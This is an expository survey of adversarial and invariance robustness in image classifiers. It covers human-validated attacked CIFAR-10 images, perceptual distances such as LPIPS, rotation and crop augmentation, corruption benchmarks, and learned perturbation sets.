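Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stuck near 71%. They first tested whether larger networks and more data would be enough. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

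L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For artificial pictures of perfect quality, the fit gave E = 0.48. The researchers also fitted a straight line that converts loss into accuracy under attack, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives about 90% when L is 0.48. According to this fit, a network of unlimited size would still misclassify about one attacked image in ten.

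They then examined the attacked images that their best network misclassified. The network had 366 million weights. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, it classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly and misclassified the other 2,629. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 and marked each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, was the fourth rater. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

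Bartoldson and colleagues divide the invalid images into two groups. *Deceptive* images, which made up 39% of the invalid ones, show an object of the wrong class, and the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. For instance, one attacked picture of a horse looks like a dog. *Ambiguous* images show no clear object.

| Result on the attacked image | Images | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
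| Network correct | 7,371 | Nobody checked |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | The original object, by the study's rule |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | About 284 | An object of another class |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | About 443 | No clear object |

For a deceptive image, the labelling oracle would return a new label, and for many of the ambiguous ones it would answer "none of these". Both groups are false accepts, because the benchmark treats the original label as still correct. On a deceptive image, the network's answer changed along with the true label, so it made neither a sensitivity error nor an invariance error. The benchmark would have marked it correct only if it had kept answering "horse" after people saw a dog. The benchmark therefore rewards invariance errors on about 3% of the test set. A robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 would be a bad sign, much as it was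 for digits at 0.4, because the network would have to make those errors to reach it.

The attack used during training is weaker than AutoAttack, but it can cause the same problem. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, a training-style attack turned the horse into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still label that picture "horse". This is their only example, so it is unknown how often models are trained on wrong labels at this limit.

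### How much the human ceiling can bear

On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's, calculated the same way, would be 85.31%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the invalid images out of the score. The network then gets 7,371 of 9,273 right, or 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

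The three raters behind these figures belonged to the research team and knew that the pictures had been attacked. The 90.46% also depends on the assumption about the 7,371 unexamined images. If people would misread some of them, the ceiling is too high, and the network's answers on those images are invariance errors. Examining only a network's failures cannot reveal these errors, and removing invalid images from the failures alone can only raise the network's score.

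The 90.46% figure is not a robust accuracy for people in the usual sense, because people were shown changes that AutoAttack had found by trying to fool the network. A search aimed at people might fool them more often within the same limit.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with the attack. The same three people also labelled the original versions of the 2,629 photographs, and their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. They therefore mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the originals, depending on whether the 25% is a drop in percentage points or a relative drop. The rule for invalid images depends only on the attacked version, so some of the 727 may have been hard to read even before the attack.

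The match between the human ceiling and the scaling formula is less impressive than it looks. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula to more of their training runs and got E = 0.52, or about 87% after the same conversion. Both values come from extending a curve far beyond the networks they trained. They estimate that reaching human accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

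### Photographs without one true label

*CIFAR-10H* is a collection of human answers that shows how uncertain the original CIFAR-10 labels can be. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs into the ten classes, with no time limit. They collected 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its thumbnails are hard to make out and some lie close to the boundary between two classes.

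These votes make the labelling oracle's answer a matter of degree. Suppose 60% of people call a thumbnail a dog and 40% call it a cat. The thumbnail has no label to preserve under the 70% rule used for the altered digits. Its label is "dog" under a simple majority rule, but a faint change to the ears could change the majority to "cat". The distance ε*(x) to the nearest image with a different label is then almost zero, but it may be large for a clear photograph of a ship. No single ε can suit both images, even if the distance measures visual similarity perfectly.

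Peterson and colleagues used the votes as training targets, so that a network learned "60% dog, 40% cat" instead of "dog". Averaged over eight network designs, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On less similar photographs, such as gazelles that should count as deer, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks were also much less confident when wrong. They resisted adversarial attacks better, though the votes record only what people saw in unaltered photographs, not what they would see after an attack.

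Comparing the 2,629 images with the CIFAR-10H votes could separate photographs that were already doubtful before the attack from those the attack made unreadable. That would give a better estimate of how many false accepts fall within the 8/255 limit.

### The benchmark since 2024

The best scores have barely changed since Bartoldson and colleagues' study. The 75.28% that Bunzel reports for July 2026 came from a modified version of the same network design, WideResNet-94-16. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% with a vision transformer trained for a very long time on a mix of real and artificial pictures. Both figures are ordinary AutoAttack scores, so invalid images still count as failures.

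Deleting 727 files from the test set isn't enough to remove the attacked images whose subject has changed, because AutoAttack produces new images for each network. A photograph of a horse that turns into a dog in an attack on one network may stay a recognisable horse in an attack on another. A fair revised score would need people to label the attacked images again for every new network. At 10,000 images per network, that costs far more than running the attack.

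### Small changes that people notice or misread

Experiments before the CIFAR-10 work had already found that small pixel changes can mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite one by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in which images made to fool ordinary networks also fooled people, but only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) later found that small ℓ2 changes to full-size ImageNet photographs could mislead people even without time pressure, and that images made to fool robust networks misled them more easily.

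A likely reason is that robust networks rely more on features that people also use. An attack on an ordinary network can exploit patterns that people don't see, while an attack on a robust network has to change something closer to the visible object. If so, as networks improve and their scores rise, false accepts should make up a larger share of their failures, and the benchmark would become less informative.

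*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports an informal demonstration with changes of up to 8/255. Fort attacked a classifier that combines evidence from many layers of a network, and showed two of the successful attacks to a lecture audience with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the classifier had. Two selected pictures are weak evidence, and the short list may have steered people. Fort also helped design the classifier, and the note defends it against an earlier attack whose code mistakenly allowed changes of up to 160/255.

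In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) used a larger sample to study a different question, whether people notice that an image has been altered. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 bird pictures, made up of ten photographs, each in its original form and with attacks of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People mostly missed the smallest changes, but they noticed changes of 4/255 more than half the time and those of 8/255 over 80% of the time.

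The participants had seen examples and were looking for alterations, so someone just glancing at a photograph would probably notice them less often. Noticing a change also doesn't mean misreading the picture, since a person can see grainy noise and still recognise the bird. But the study undermines the claim that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible, at least on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. That claim was the main reason to expect no false accepts at this limit, so whether the label still applies has to be checked separately.

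### Different limits for different parts of a picture

Redgrave and Czajka's main proposal is a training method that replaces the single limit on pixel changes with a map of limits. The map sets the limit to zero in the regions of each training photograph that matter for its class and allows changes of up to 8/255 everywhere else. To find those regions, either people outline the object or the method selects the pixels that most influence a robust network's answer. An attack during training cannot change those regions, so the label copied from the original photograph is more likely to be right for the altered one.

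The method improved accuracy on bird species, where small details of plumage matter. With ResNet-50, a common network design, standard adversarial training gave 34.63% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 4.59% under attacks of 8/255. Using human outlines raised accuracy to 52.28% on unaltered photographs and slightly, to 5.04%, under attack. Using maps made by a network gave 57.21% on unaltered photographs but only 1.64% under attack. These maps sometimes include things outside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder, which may help the classifier guess the species.

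Redgrave and Czajka also tested an earlier method with the opposite rule, which keeps the full limit on the regions that matter and lowers it elsewhere. The two methods gave similar results on CIFAR-10 with a small network, so the location of the limits may not explain the gains.

| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 74.39% | 28.40% |
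| No changes in important regions | 82.34% | 35.10% |
| Smaller changes outside important regions | 79.99% | 34.89% |

If opposite maps help almost equally, part of the benefit may come from training on fewer or smaller changes. With a larger network, both methods gave lower robust accuracy at 8/255 than standard adversarial training. As with other robust accuracy scores, we cannot tell from these scores whether protecting the object reduces invariance errors. Another drawback of a zero limit is that training then includes no changes in the light on the object.

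### Measuring distance inside a network

Another approach is to compare images by their *activations* in a network trained on photographs. The network turns an image into successive layers of these numbers, which record how strongly each part of the image matches the patterns the network has learned. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later layers to textures and parts of objects. Two images with very different pixels can have similar activations.

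*LPIPS*, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, turns this into a distance. It works as follows.

1. Feed both images through the same trained network.
2. In several layers, scale the activations at each position to a common length, so that overall strength does not dominate.
3. Subtract one set of activations from the other, and multiply each kind of activation by a learned weight.
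4. Square the differences, add them up at each position, average over the positions and add the results from all the layers.

The weights in LPIPS are fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks more like an original, not to the labels people would give those pictures.

Swain, Kumar and colleagues (2023) explain in *SPAT* that researchers turned to measures of visual similarity such as LPIPS because simple formulas based on pixel differences often disagree with people about blurred or slightly warped pictures. They describe LPIPS as a close model of human perception and use it to judge whether an attacked image still looks like the original. Addepalli and colleagues added the same type of measure to their CIFAR-10 training.

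Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi made a network-based distance the basis of training itself, in a method called *perceptual adversarial training*. The training formula stays the same, but the perturbation set becomes

S(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε },

where d compares network activations as LPIPS does. The search for a damaging image can then shift colours, bend outlines or add noise, in any combination that keeps d small. The hope is that the classifier will also resist kinds of attack that nobody included in training, because many of them produce images inside the same set. A designer need not list each kind of change, but the set is only as good as d.

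The averaging in step 4 may give too little weight to changes in small objects. The repainted patch at the start of this section covers 3% of the picture, so about 97% of positions in the early layers hardly change. Later layers respond to wider areas and pick up more of the difference, but a small object can still contribute little to the total. A new colour cast over the whole scene affects every position, although it matters less than the patch to a person naming the object.

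LPIPS also doesn't account for the classifier's task. It gives the same distance for a change from yellow to red plumage whether the classifier separates birds from bicycles or names species. The change should leave the first classifier's answer the same but may change the second's, so no single distance limit can suit both. A distance that always ranked images correctly for a given task would amount to a perfect classifier, as the digits showed.

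The network inside LPIPS can also introduce errors. If a small pixel change can alter a classifier's activations enough to change its answer, a similar change can in principle give two nearly identical images a large LPIPS distance. One could also search for an image that people read differently but whose activations stay close to the original's. Adversarial training is likely to find such errors where they exist.

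Swain and colleagues found that their own attack could change an image's true label. The attack compresses an image into a short latent code, alters the code, and uses a generator to rebuild the picture. The resulting images tend to be plausible, but an altered code can cross into another class. The classifier is then counted as wrong for answering "cat" when the picture now shows a cat. They note that the papers on three of four earlier attacks of this type had not reported or addressed the problem. To reduce it, they also train the code to predict the class, which pushes the codes of different classes further apart. This makes a changed label less likely but does not rule it out.

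They also define an ideal distance as the one people would perceive, and count two images as similar when that distance is below a threshold. They accept that the threshold may vary from one image to the next, so a learned distance still needs a separate threshold for each photograph, or a person to check the result.

### Robust classifiers beyond the limit

All these methods require a classifier to be stable near a photograph, but they place few requirements on its answers for images further away. Reznik's experiment with four robust ImageNet classifiers included a harder test than the one described for digits. It compared each classifier's answers with people's on images designed to make that classifier disagree with another. The classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85%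 of the time.

The four classifiers' scores had to average 50%. Each image made two classifiers choose opposite categories, and people had to pick one of the two, so exactly one of those classifiers matched any given person's choice. One classifier could still have scored far above the others if it had categorized images much as people do, but none scored that high. Even on pictures that all ten viewers labelled the same way, the four scores stayed between 45.3% and 54.5%.

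This constraint does not apply to Reznik's results for the 17 classifiers that were not used to make the images. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not match people significantly better. A sample of 17 could miss a modest link, but these results give no reason to expect that raising robust accuracy at 4/255 by a few points will bring a classifier's categories closer to ours.

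## Rotations, crops and colour changes: listing the harmless changes by hand

A designer can list the harmless changes by hand instead of using distances between images. Each one is a transformation with a few adjustable numbers, such as the angle of a rotation, the number of pixels in a shift, or the strength of a blur or hue change. The designer sets a range for each number, and the classifier must give the same answer throughout those ranges. The list can easily include a one-pixel shift, which almost any useful ℓ∞ limit excludes.

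Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used a list with only two entries, rotation and shift. With the centre of the image at (0, 0), their transformation moves the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The perturbation set contains every version of x rotated by an angle θ of at most 30 degrees and shifted by δu and δv of at most about 10% of the image size. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. The researchers chose these ranges to keep the altered image visually similar to the original, relying on their own judgement rather than a panel's.

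*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) combines rotation, shifting, cropping and scaling in one transformation described by six numbers, and sets a single limit on the overall size of those numbers. This is convenient for a search program, but it again requires a measure of distance, so someone must decide how many degrees of rotation count as much as one pixel of shift.

### Searching three numbers

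A set with three adjustable numbers is small enough to search almost exhaustively. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 versions of each image. They compared this grid with two searches that need less computation. One tries ten random versions and keeps the one the classifier handles worst, and the other takes 200 small steps in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks under each search.

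| Dataset | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Stepwise search | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

The stepwise search, which works well inside a pixel ball, does no better on CIFAR-10 than a single random change. As the angle varies, the loss rises and falls many times, and the search stops at a low peak. Even the grid may miss the worst case on ImageNet, where the neighbouring shifts it tries are 12 pixels apart.

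Rotating an image cuts off its corners, so the object may sometimes leave the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this explained the errors by placing each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost. Grid accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so most of the errors are sensitivity errors.

Adversarial training against bounded pixel changes did not help much. On the grid, an MNIST network trained this way scored 1.2%, far below the ordinary network's 26.0%. On CIFAR-10, the training raised the score only from 2.8% to 6.0%.

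Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images largely solved the problem on MNIST and raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.9%. On ImageNet it raised grid accuracy by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image worked better. Grid accuracy reached 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, with no loss on unaltered ImageNet photographs, but training took about six times as long as usual. Adding a vote over the network's answers for several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each test image raised the scores to 82% and 56%.

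### A 6 turned six times

A handwritten 6 turned by 30 degrees, the limit in these experiments, still looks like a 6. Someone comparing the images before and after any one such turn would probably call the change harmless, but after six turns the digit is upside down and looks like a 9.

Suppose a classifier f must give the same answer on any two images that differ by a rotation of at most 30 degrees. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees in six equal steps gives seven images, x₀ to x₆, the last of which is a 9. Each image differs from the next by 30 degrees, so f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(x₆). If the classifier reads the 6 correctly, it must also call the 9 a 6, which is an invariance error. A smaller limit does not help, because 180 rotations of one degree also turn the 6 into a 9.

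In a mathematical *equivalence class*, anything equivalent to one member is equivalent to all of them. Rotations of at most 30 degrees don't produce such a class, and neither do most other changes on a designer's list. Darkening a photograph by a tenth is harmless, but doing it twenty times leaves about 12% of the brightness. A left-right mirror flip is an exception, because a second flip restores the original.

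A limited range therefore makes sense only when measured from a fixed starting point. In practice the starting points are the images in the collection, which already vary. A 6 that the writer slanted by 20 degrees ends up at 50 degrees after an allowed turn of 30 degrees. The voting method of Engstrom and colleagues also turns its copies of an image by up to 15 degrees. An image that an attacker has already turned by 30 degrees may therefore reach the network at 45.

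As a 6 is rotated into a 9, a good classifier has to change its answer at some point, and there two almost identical images get different labels. This is not necessarily an error, because the labelling oracle must also change its answer somewhere, perhaps with "none of these" in between, when the digit lies on its side.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-P, a test built from repeated small changes to images. Each sequence has more than 30 frames, and in most sequences each frame is a slightly altered version of the one before, for example shifted by one more pixel. The score measures how often the classifier's answer changes between neighbouring frames. When the scale changed, a ResNet-18 changed its answer 15.6% of the time, or four to five times over 30 steps. Nearly all of these changes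 must be errors, because the sequences are too short to alter what the photograph shows. With a much longer sequence, a person would need to check whether the first label still applied.

Whether an upside-down 6 is a 9 also depends on the task. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, note that a 6 keeps its label under rotation only until it becomes a 9. Yet they also trained a network to 98.9% accuracy on a version of MNIST in which every digit is rotated by a random angle and keeps its original label. Random guessing between 6s and 9s, which make up about a fifth of the digits, would have produced an error rate of about 10%, so handwritten 6s and 9s evidently differ in more than orientation. Rotation by any angle is therefore a nuisance change for that collection, but a panel that saw only the upside-down 6 would probably call it a 9.

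When every angle is allowed, two rotations in a row always amount to another allowed rotation, and averaging a network's output over all angles makes it exactly invariant to rotation. Averaging over a limited range does not guarantee invariance, as Benton and colleagues show for rotations of up to 90 degrees either way. The average for an upright image covers angles from −90 to 90 degrees, while the average for the same image turned by 90 degrees covers 0 to 180. The two averages share only half of their angles, so they can differ.

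Averaging over every transformation takes a lot of computation. *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves that, for the statistical problems it covers, a small random selection of transformations gives on average the full accuracy benefit of a known symmetry. Exact invariance, for a sufficiently flexible family of models, requires averaging over the complete set. These results apply only to sets in which repeatedly applying the transformations always gives another member of the set, so they do not help a designer decide how far a 6 can be rotated and still count as a 6.

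### One crop range for a thousand classes

A range of crop sizes can also be right for one class and wrong for another. Most ImageNet classifiers train on *random resized crops*. The program cuts out a random part of the photograph, often as little as 8% of its area, enlarges it to the standard size and keeps the original label. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, 8% is a patch of about 63 × 63 pixels.

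Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks with different lower limits on the crop size and averaged the results over 20 runs. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but sharply reduced it for some classes, from 68% to 46% for "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% for "academic gown". The harm can carry over to other tasks. When they reused the networks to classify species in another collection, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30%.

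They also tested, for each of the 1,000 classes, the hypothesis that cropping had improved accuracy. They rejected it for 4.5% of classes at 95% confidence. That is weak evidence, since up to 5% of such tests can fail by chance, but the share was still 2.6% at 99% confidence, which is more than chance explains. The share also depends on the network. At 95% confidence, it was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for a newer design called ConvNeXt.

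One explanation is that, as crops get smaller, some classes become unrecognisable sooner than others. Balestriero and colleagues ran six trained networks on crops of different sizes. Some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the image, while others became harder to recognise at about 50%. Covering part of the image and changing its colours gave the same pattern. These tests use networks in place of the oracle, so they measure how much of the image a network needs, which may differ from what a person needs.

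Lost labels cannot fully explain why some classes were harmed. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and does not alter the images, also helped some classes and harmed others. When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the harmed classes but continued to crop the rest, accuracy on the harmed classes did not recover.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found two reasons for these results. The first is that many ImageNet photographs have more than one correct label, and much of the most striking loss came from faults in the original labels. They rescored the networks with revised labels, checked by people, that allow several correct answers per photograph. For the 50 classes that small crops had harmed most, the average loss shrank from 5% to 1%, and no class lost more than 11%.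 Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels in their experiments, but under the revised labels it was highest with the smallest crops.

The second reason is that cropping makes classes overlap. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but the training label is still "car". This is a false accept, and a network that learns from it starts to label wheels as cars. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions in the worst-affected classes into four types.

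| Type of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects of different classes | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Different objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Two names for practically the same thing | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects that look alike when cropped | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Other transformations cause similar confusions. Changes of colour, for example, often affect pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture.

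The overlap explains why sparing the harmed classes did not help. If cropped cars make the classifier worse at recognising wheels, the designer has to crop cars differently. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for the classes that the classifier wrongly chose much more often after training on small crops, and gave each a milder range of crops.

| Crops during training | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
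|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Down to 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

With the milder ranges, the harmed classes regain almost half of the accuracy they lose between the second row and the first, while overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the same validation images were used to choose the ranges and to measure the result. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) instead tries to stop augmentation from widening the gap between the best and worst classes, and reports progress on five datasets.

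### Learning the ranges from data

Setting a range for every transformation and every class by hand would be slow, so several groups have tried to learn the ranges. The method of Benton and colleagues, *Augerino*, treats the range as one more adjustable number in training. For rotation, it minimises

E [ L(f(x turned by rθ), y) ] − λθ²

where θ is the largest allowed angle, r is a random number between −1 and 1, and λ is a small positive constant. The first term is the usual loss on a randomly turned image. The second rewards a wider range. While extra rotation does no harm, the loss stays flat and the reward pushes θ up. Once the turned images start to resemble images with another label, the loss rises steeply and θ stops growing.

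Benton and colleagues tested this on pictures of two video-game characters, each tilted up to 45 degrees from upright or upside down. The network had to identify both the character and which way up it was. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees either way. This is correct because a picture already tilted by 45 degrees can turn another 45 before it lies on its side. In another test the label was the angle of a face, so no rotation was harmless, and the learned range shrank to 0.003 radians, less than a fifth of a degree.

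On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy, against 92.6% for a standard fixed list and 90.6% for no augmentation. It used four transformed copies of each image during training. With one copy, it scored 92.2%, slightly below the fixed list, so the learned ranges may not explain all of the improvement. Augerino also learned ranges for brightness and contrast on another set of photographs, where accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.7%.

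Later methods address some of Augerino's limits. Augerino learns one range for all inputs, while *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) learns a separate range for each class. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) builds the transformations into the network. It also recovers the correct angle for the video-game characters, but not when its reward for wide ranges is replaced with Augerino's. Some such reward is needed, because without one the range tends to shrink to nothing. *LieAugmenter* (2025), another method of this kind, takes about 50% longer to train than an improved Augerino on one rotation task.

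The learned range depends on which labelled images are in the collection. If the collection had 6s but no 9s, little in Augerino's loss would stop the rotation range from growing to 180 degrees. Someone still has to write the list of transformations, because Augerino learns only how far each one may go.

### Listed and unlisted corruptions

The best-known fixed list for photographs is *ImageNet-C*, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, frost, fog, compression, and changes of brightness and contrast. Unlike robust accuracy, the score is an average over all the corruptions. Before averaging, the classifier's errors on each type are divided by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that easy and hard corruptions count about equally.

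ResNet-50 scored 76.7% on this scale, where lower is better. Most of its improvement over AlexNet came from higher accuracy on clean photographs. ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did, scoring 105% on a measure of that loss.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the listed corruptions, because the score would then overstate a classifier's robustness. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had shown how much better networks can do on distortions they were trained on than on new ones. They trained networks on distorted photographs in 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. Networks trained on one type of distortion beat people on that type. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform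 noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises scored only 11% to 14% on the one left out, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Training on one kind of change can sometimes help a classifier handle others. When researchers trained a ResNet-50 partly on photographs repainted in the style of artworks, its error score on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7% to 69.3%, although ImageNet-C does not include repainting. Such gains need checking on a second set of corruptions, since the changes used in training may resemble those in the first. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) tested this with ten new corruptions, such as ripples of refracted light, and found that some augmentations worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions.

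The list also has gaps. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no rotations, shifts or objects blocking the view.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that the large web collections used to train recent models already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that the model was trained on similar corruptions. The team designed six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, and tested a large web-trained network before and after training it on them.

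| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures with matching colours | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Image rebuilt from bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Shifted segments and colours, like a digital glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of bright and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Patches of other images stuck on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

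Training a model on the exact distortions it will face still makes a large difference, but recent models cope much better than the networks of 2018 did with distortions they weren't trained on. Li and colleagues compared 58 vision models with 19 people tested in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and clearly beat the best person on the other three. The models often misclassified different images than people did.

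Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard network could only guess, which makes it less clear what counts as a correct answer. If people can no longer name the object, the oracle's answer is "none of these", even if a model can recover the original label from traces in the background. The participants saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, so a panel with more time might recognise more of them.

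### Changes without a formula

The snow, frost and fog in ImageNet-C are patterns that a program lays over a finished photograph. Real snow also settles on roofs and branches, hides road markings and brightens shadows from below. To reproduce those effects, a program would need the shape of the scene and the direction each surface faces, which the pixels do not directly record.

Ageing is even harder to write as a formula. Skin, hair and the shape of the face change together, and differently for each person, so a program can't age a face from 30 to 60 by changing a single number. To change the background, a program must find the object's outline and then choose from an endless variety of places, which have no natural order from mild to severe. Nobody can write formulas for these changes, but photographs of all of them are easy to collect.

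## Lighting and weather: learning the harmless changes from example images

In 2020 two groups proposed training a generator on such photographs and using its output as the perturbation set. Wong and Kolter start from pairs of images of the same scene under different conditions. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, start from two unpaired collections, such as street signs in clear weather and other street signs in snow.

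Paired images of the same scene carry information that separate collections of images lack. If someone photographs a table twice and moves only the lamp, the two photographs differ only in lighting, so a classifier should give them the same label. But pairs are hard to get for many conditions. A photographer who wants the same street with and without snow may have to wait months, and by then the parked cars will have moved.

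### A generator trained on pairs

Wong and Kolter use a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which has three networks. For an image x and its altered version x̃, training works as follows.

1. The encoder looks at both images and describes the change between them as a latent code. For each number in the code it gives a mean and a spread instead of one exact value.
2. The prior network looks only at x and predicts which codes are likely for that image.
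3. The generator g receives x and a code drawn from the encoder's range, and tries to rebuild x̃.

Training adjusts all three networks to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x) )

The first term grows as the squared pixel difference between g(z, x) and x̃ shrinks. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes, q, is from the prior network's, p. Without this penalty, the encoder could put the code for "lamp on the left" anywhere, and someone who had only x could not find it. The penalty also discourages the code from carrying more information than the change requires. The code need not describe the objects in the scene, because g already receives x.

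The perturbation set uses only the prior network and the generator. For each image, the prior network gives a centre μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and S(x) contains g(z, x) for every z = μ(x) + u·σ(x) with ‖u‖ ≤ ε. To choose ε, Wong and Kolter encode pairs held back from training and take the largest distance between a code and its centre. A set of that size may also include changes that nobody photographed. They accept this because, when studying attacks, they prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small.

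The method may not need many altered versions of each image. On MNIST, Wong and Kolter trained generators to rotate, resize and move digits. A generator trained on one altered version of each digit reproduced new alterations as accurately as one trained on an unlimited number.

### Two properties of a learned set

A generator may fail to produce the changes it was meant to learn, so Wong and Kolter define two properties that anyone can measure on new pairs.

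- *Necessary subset*: for a real pair (x, x̃), S(x) contains some image x′ whose distance from x̃ is at most δ.
- *Sufficient likelihood*: if one draws codes at random from the allowed range, the resulting distribution over images gives x̃ a probability density of at least δ.

Two theorems connect these properties to the training objective. Let e be the generator's average squared error in rebuilding x̃ from the encoder's codes, and let r be a radius within which a fraction 1 − α of those codes lie. The first theorem guarantees that, if ε is large enough, S(x) contains an image whose squared distance from x̃ is at most e/(1 − α), which is 2e when α = 0.5. The required ε exceeds r by an amount that grows with the divergence and approaches zero only as the divergence does.

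The main step of the proof shows that at least one code within r has an error of at most e/(1 − α). If every code within r had a larger error, those codes alone would push the average above e. The rest of the proof uses the divergence to limit how far that code can lie from the prior network's centre, which gives the required ε.

The second theorem bounds the average error over random codes from the set by H·e/(1 − α), where H grows exponentially with the divergence and the radius. For the corruption generator described below, the divergence is about 69, which makes H so large that the bound has no practical meaning. Both theorems also apply only to pairs on which training has succeeded. Measurements on test images are better evidence. The closest image in the set had a mean squared error of 0.005 per pixel value, and random samples averaged 0.029.

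### Searching the code for the worst image

Adversarial training needs little change to work with a generator, because the same stepwise search can move through the codes instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter take 7 steps during training and 50 during testing. Trying every combination, as Engstrom and colleagues did with 775 rotations and shifts, is impossible when a code has hundreds of numbers. A longer search might find images that cause more errors, so the robust accuracies below are upper limits.

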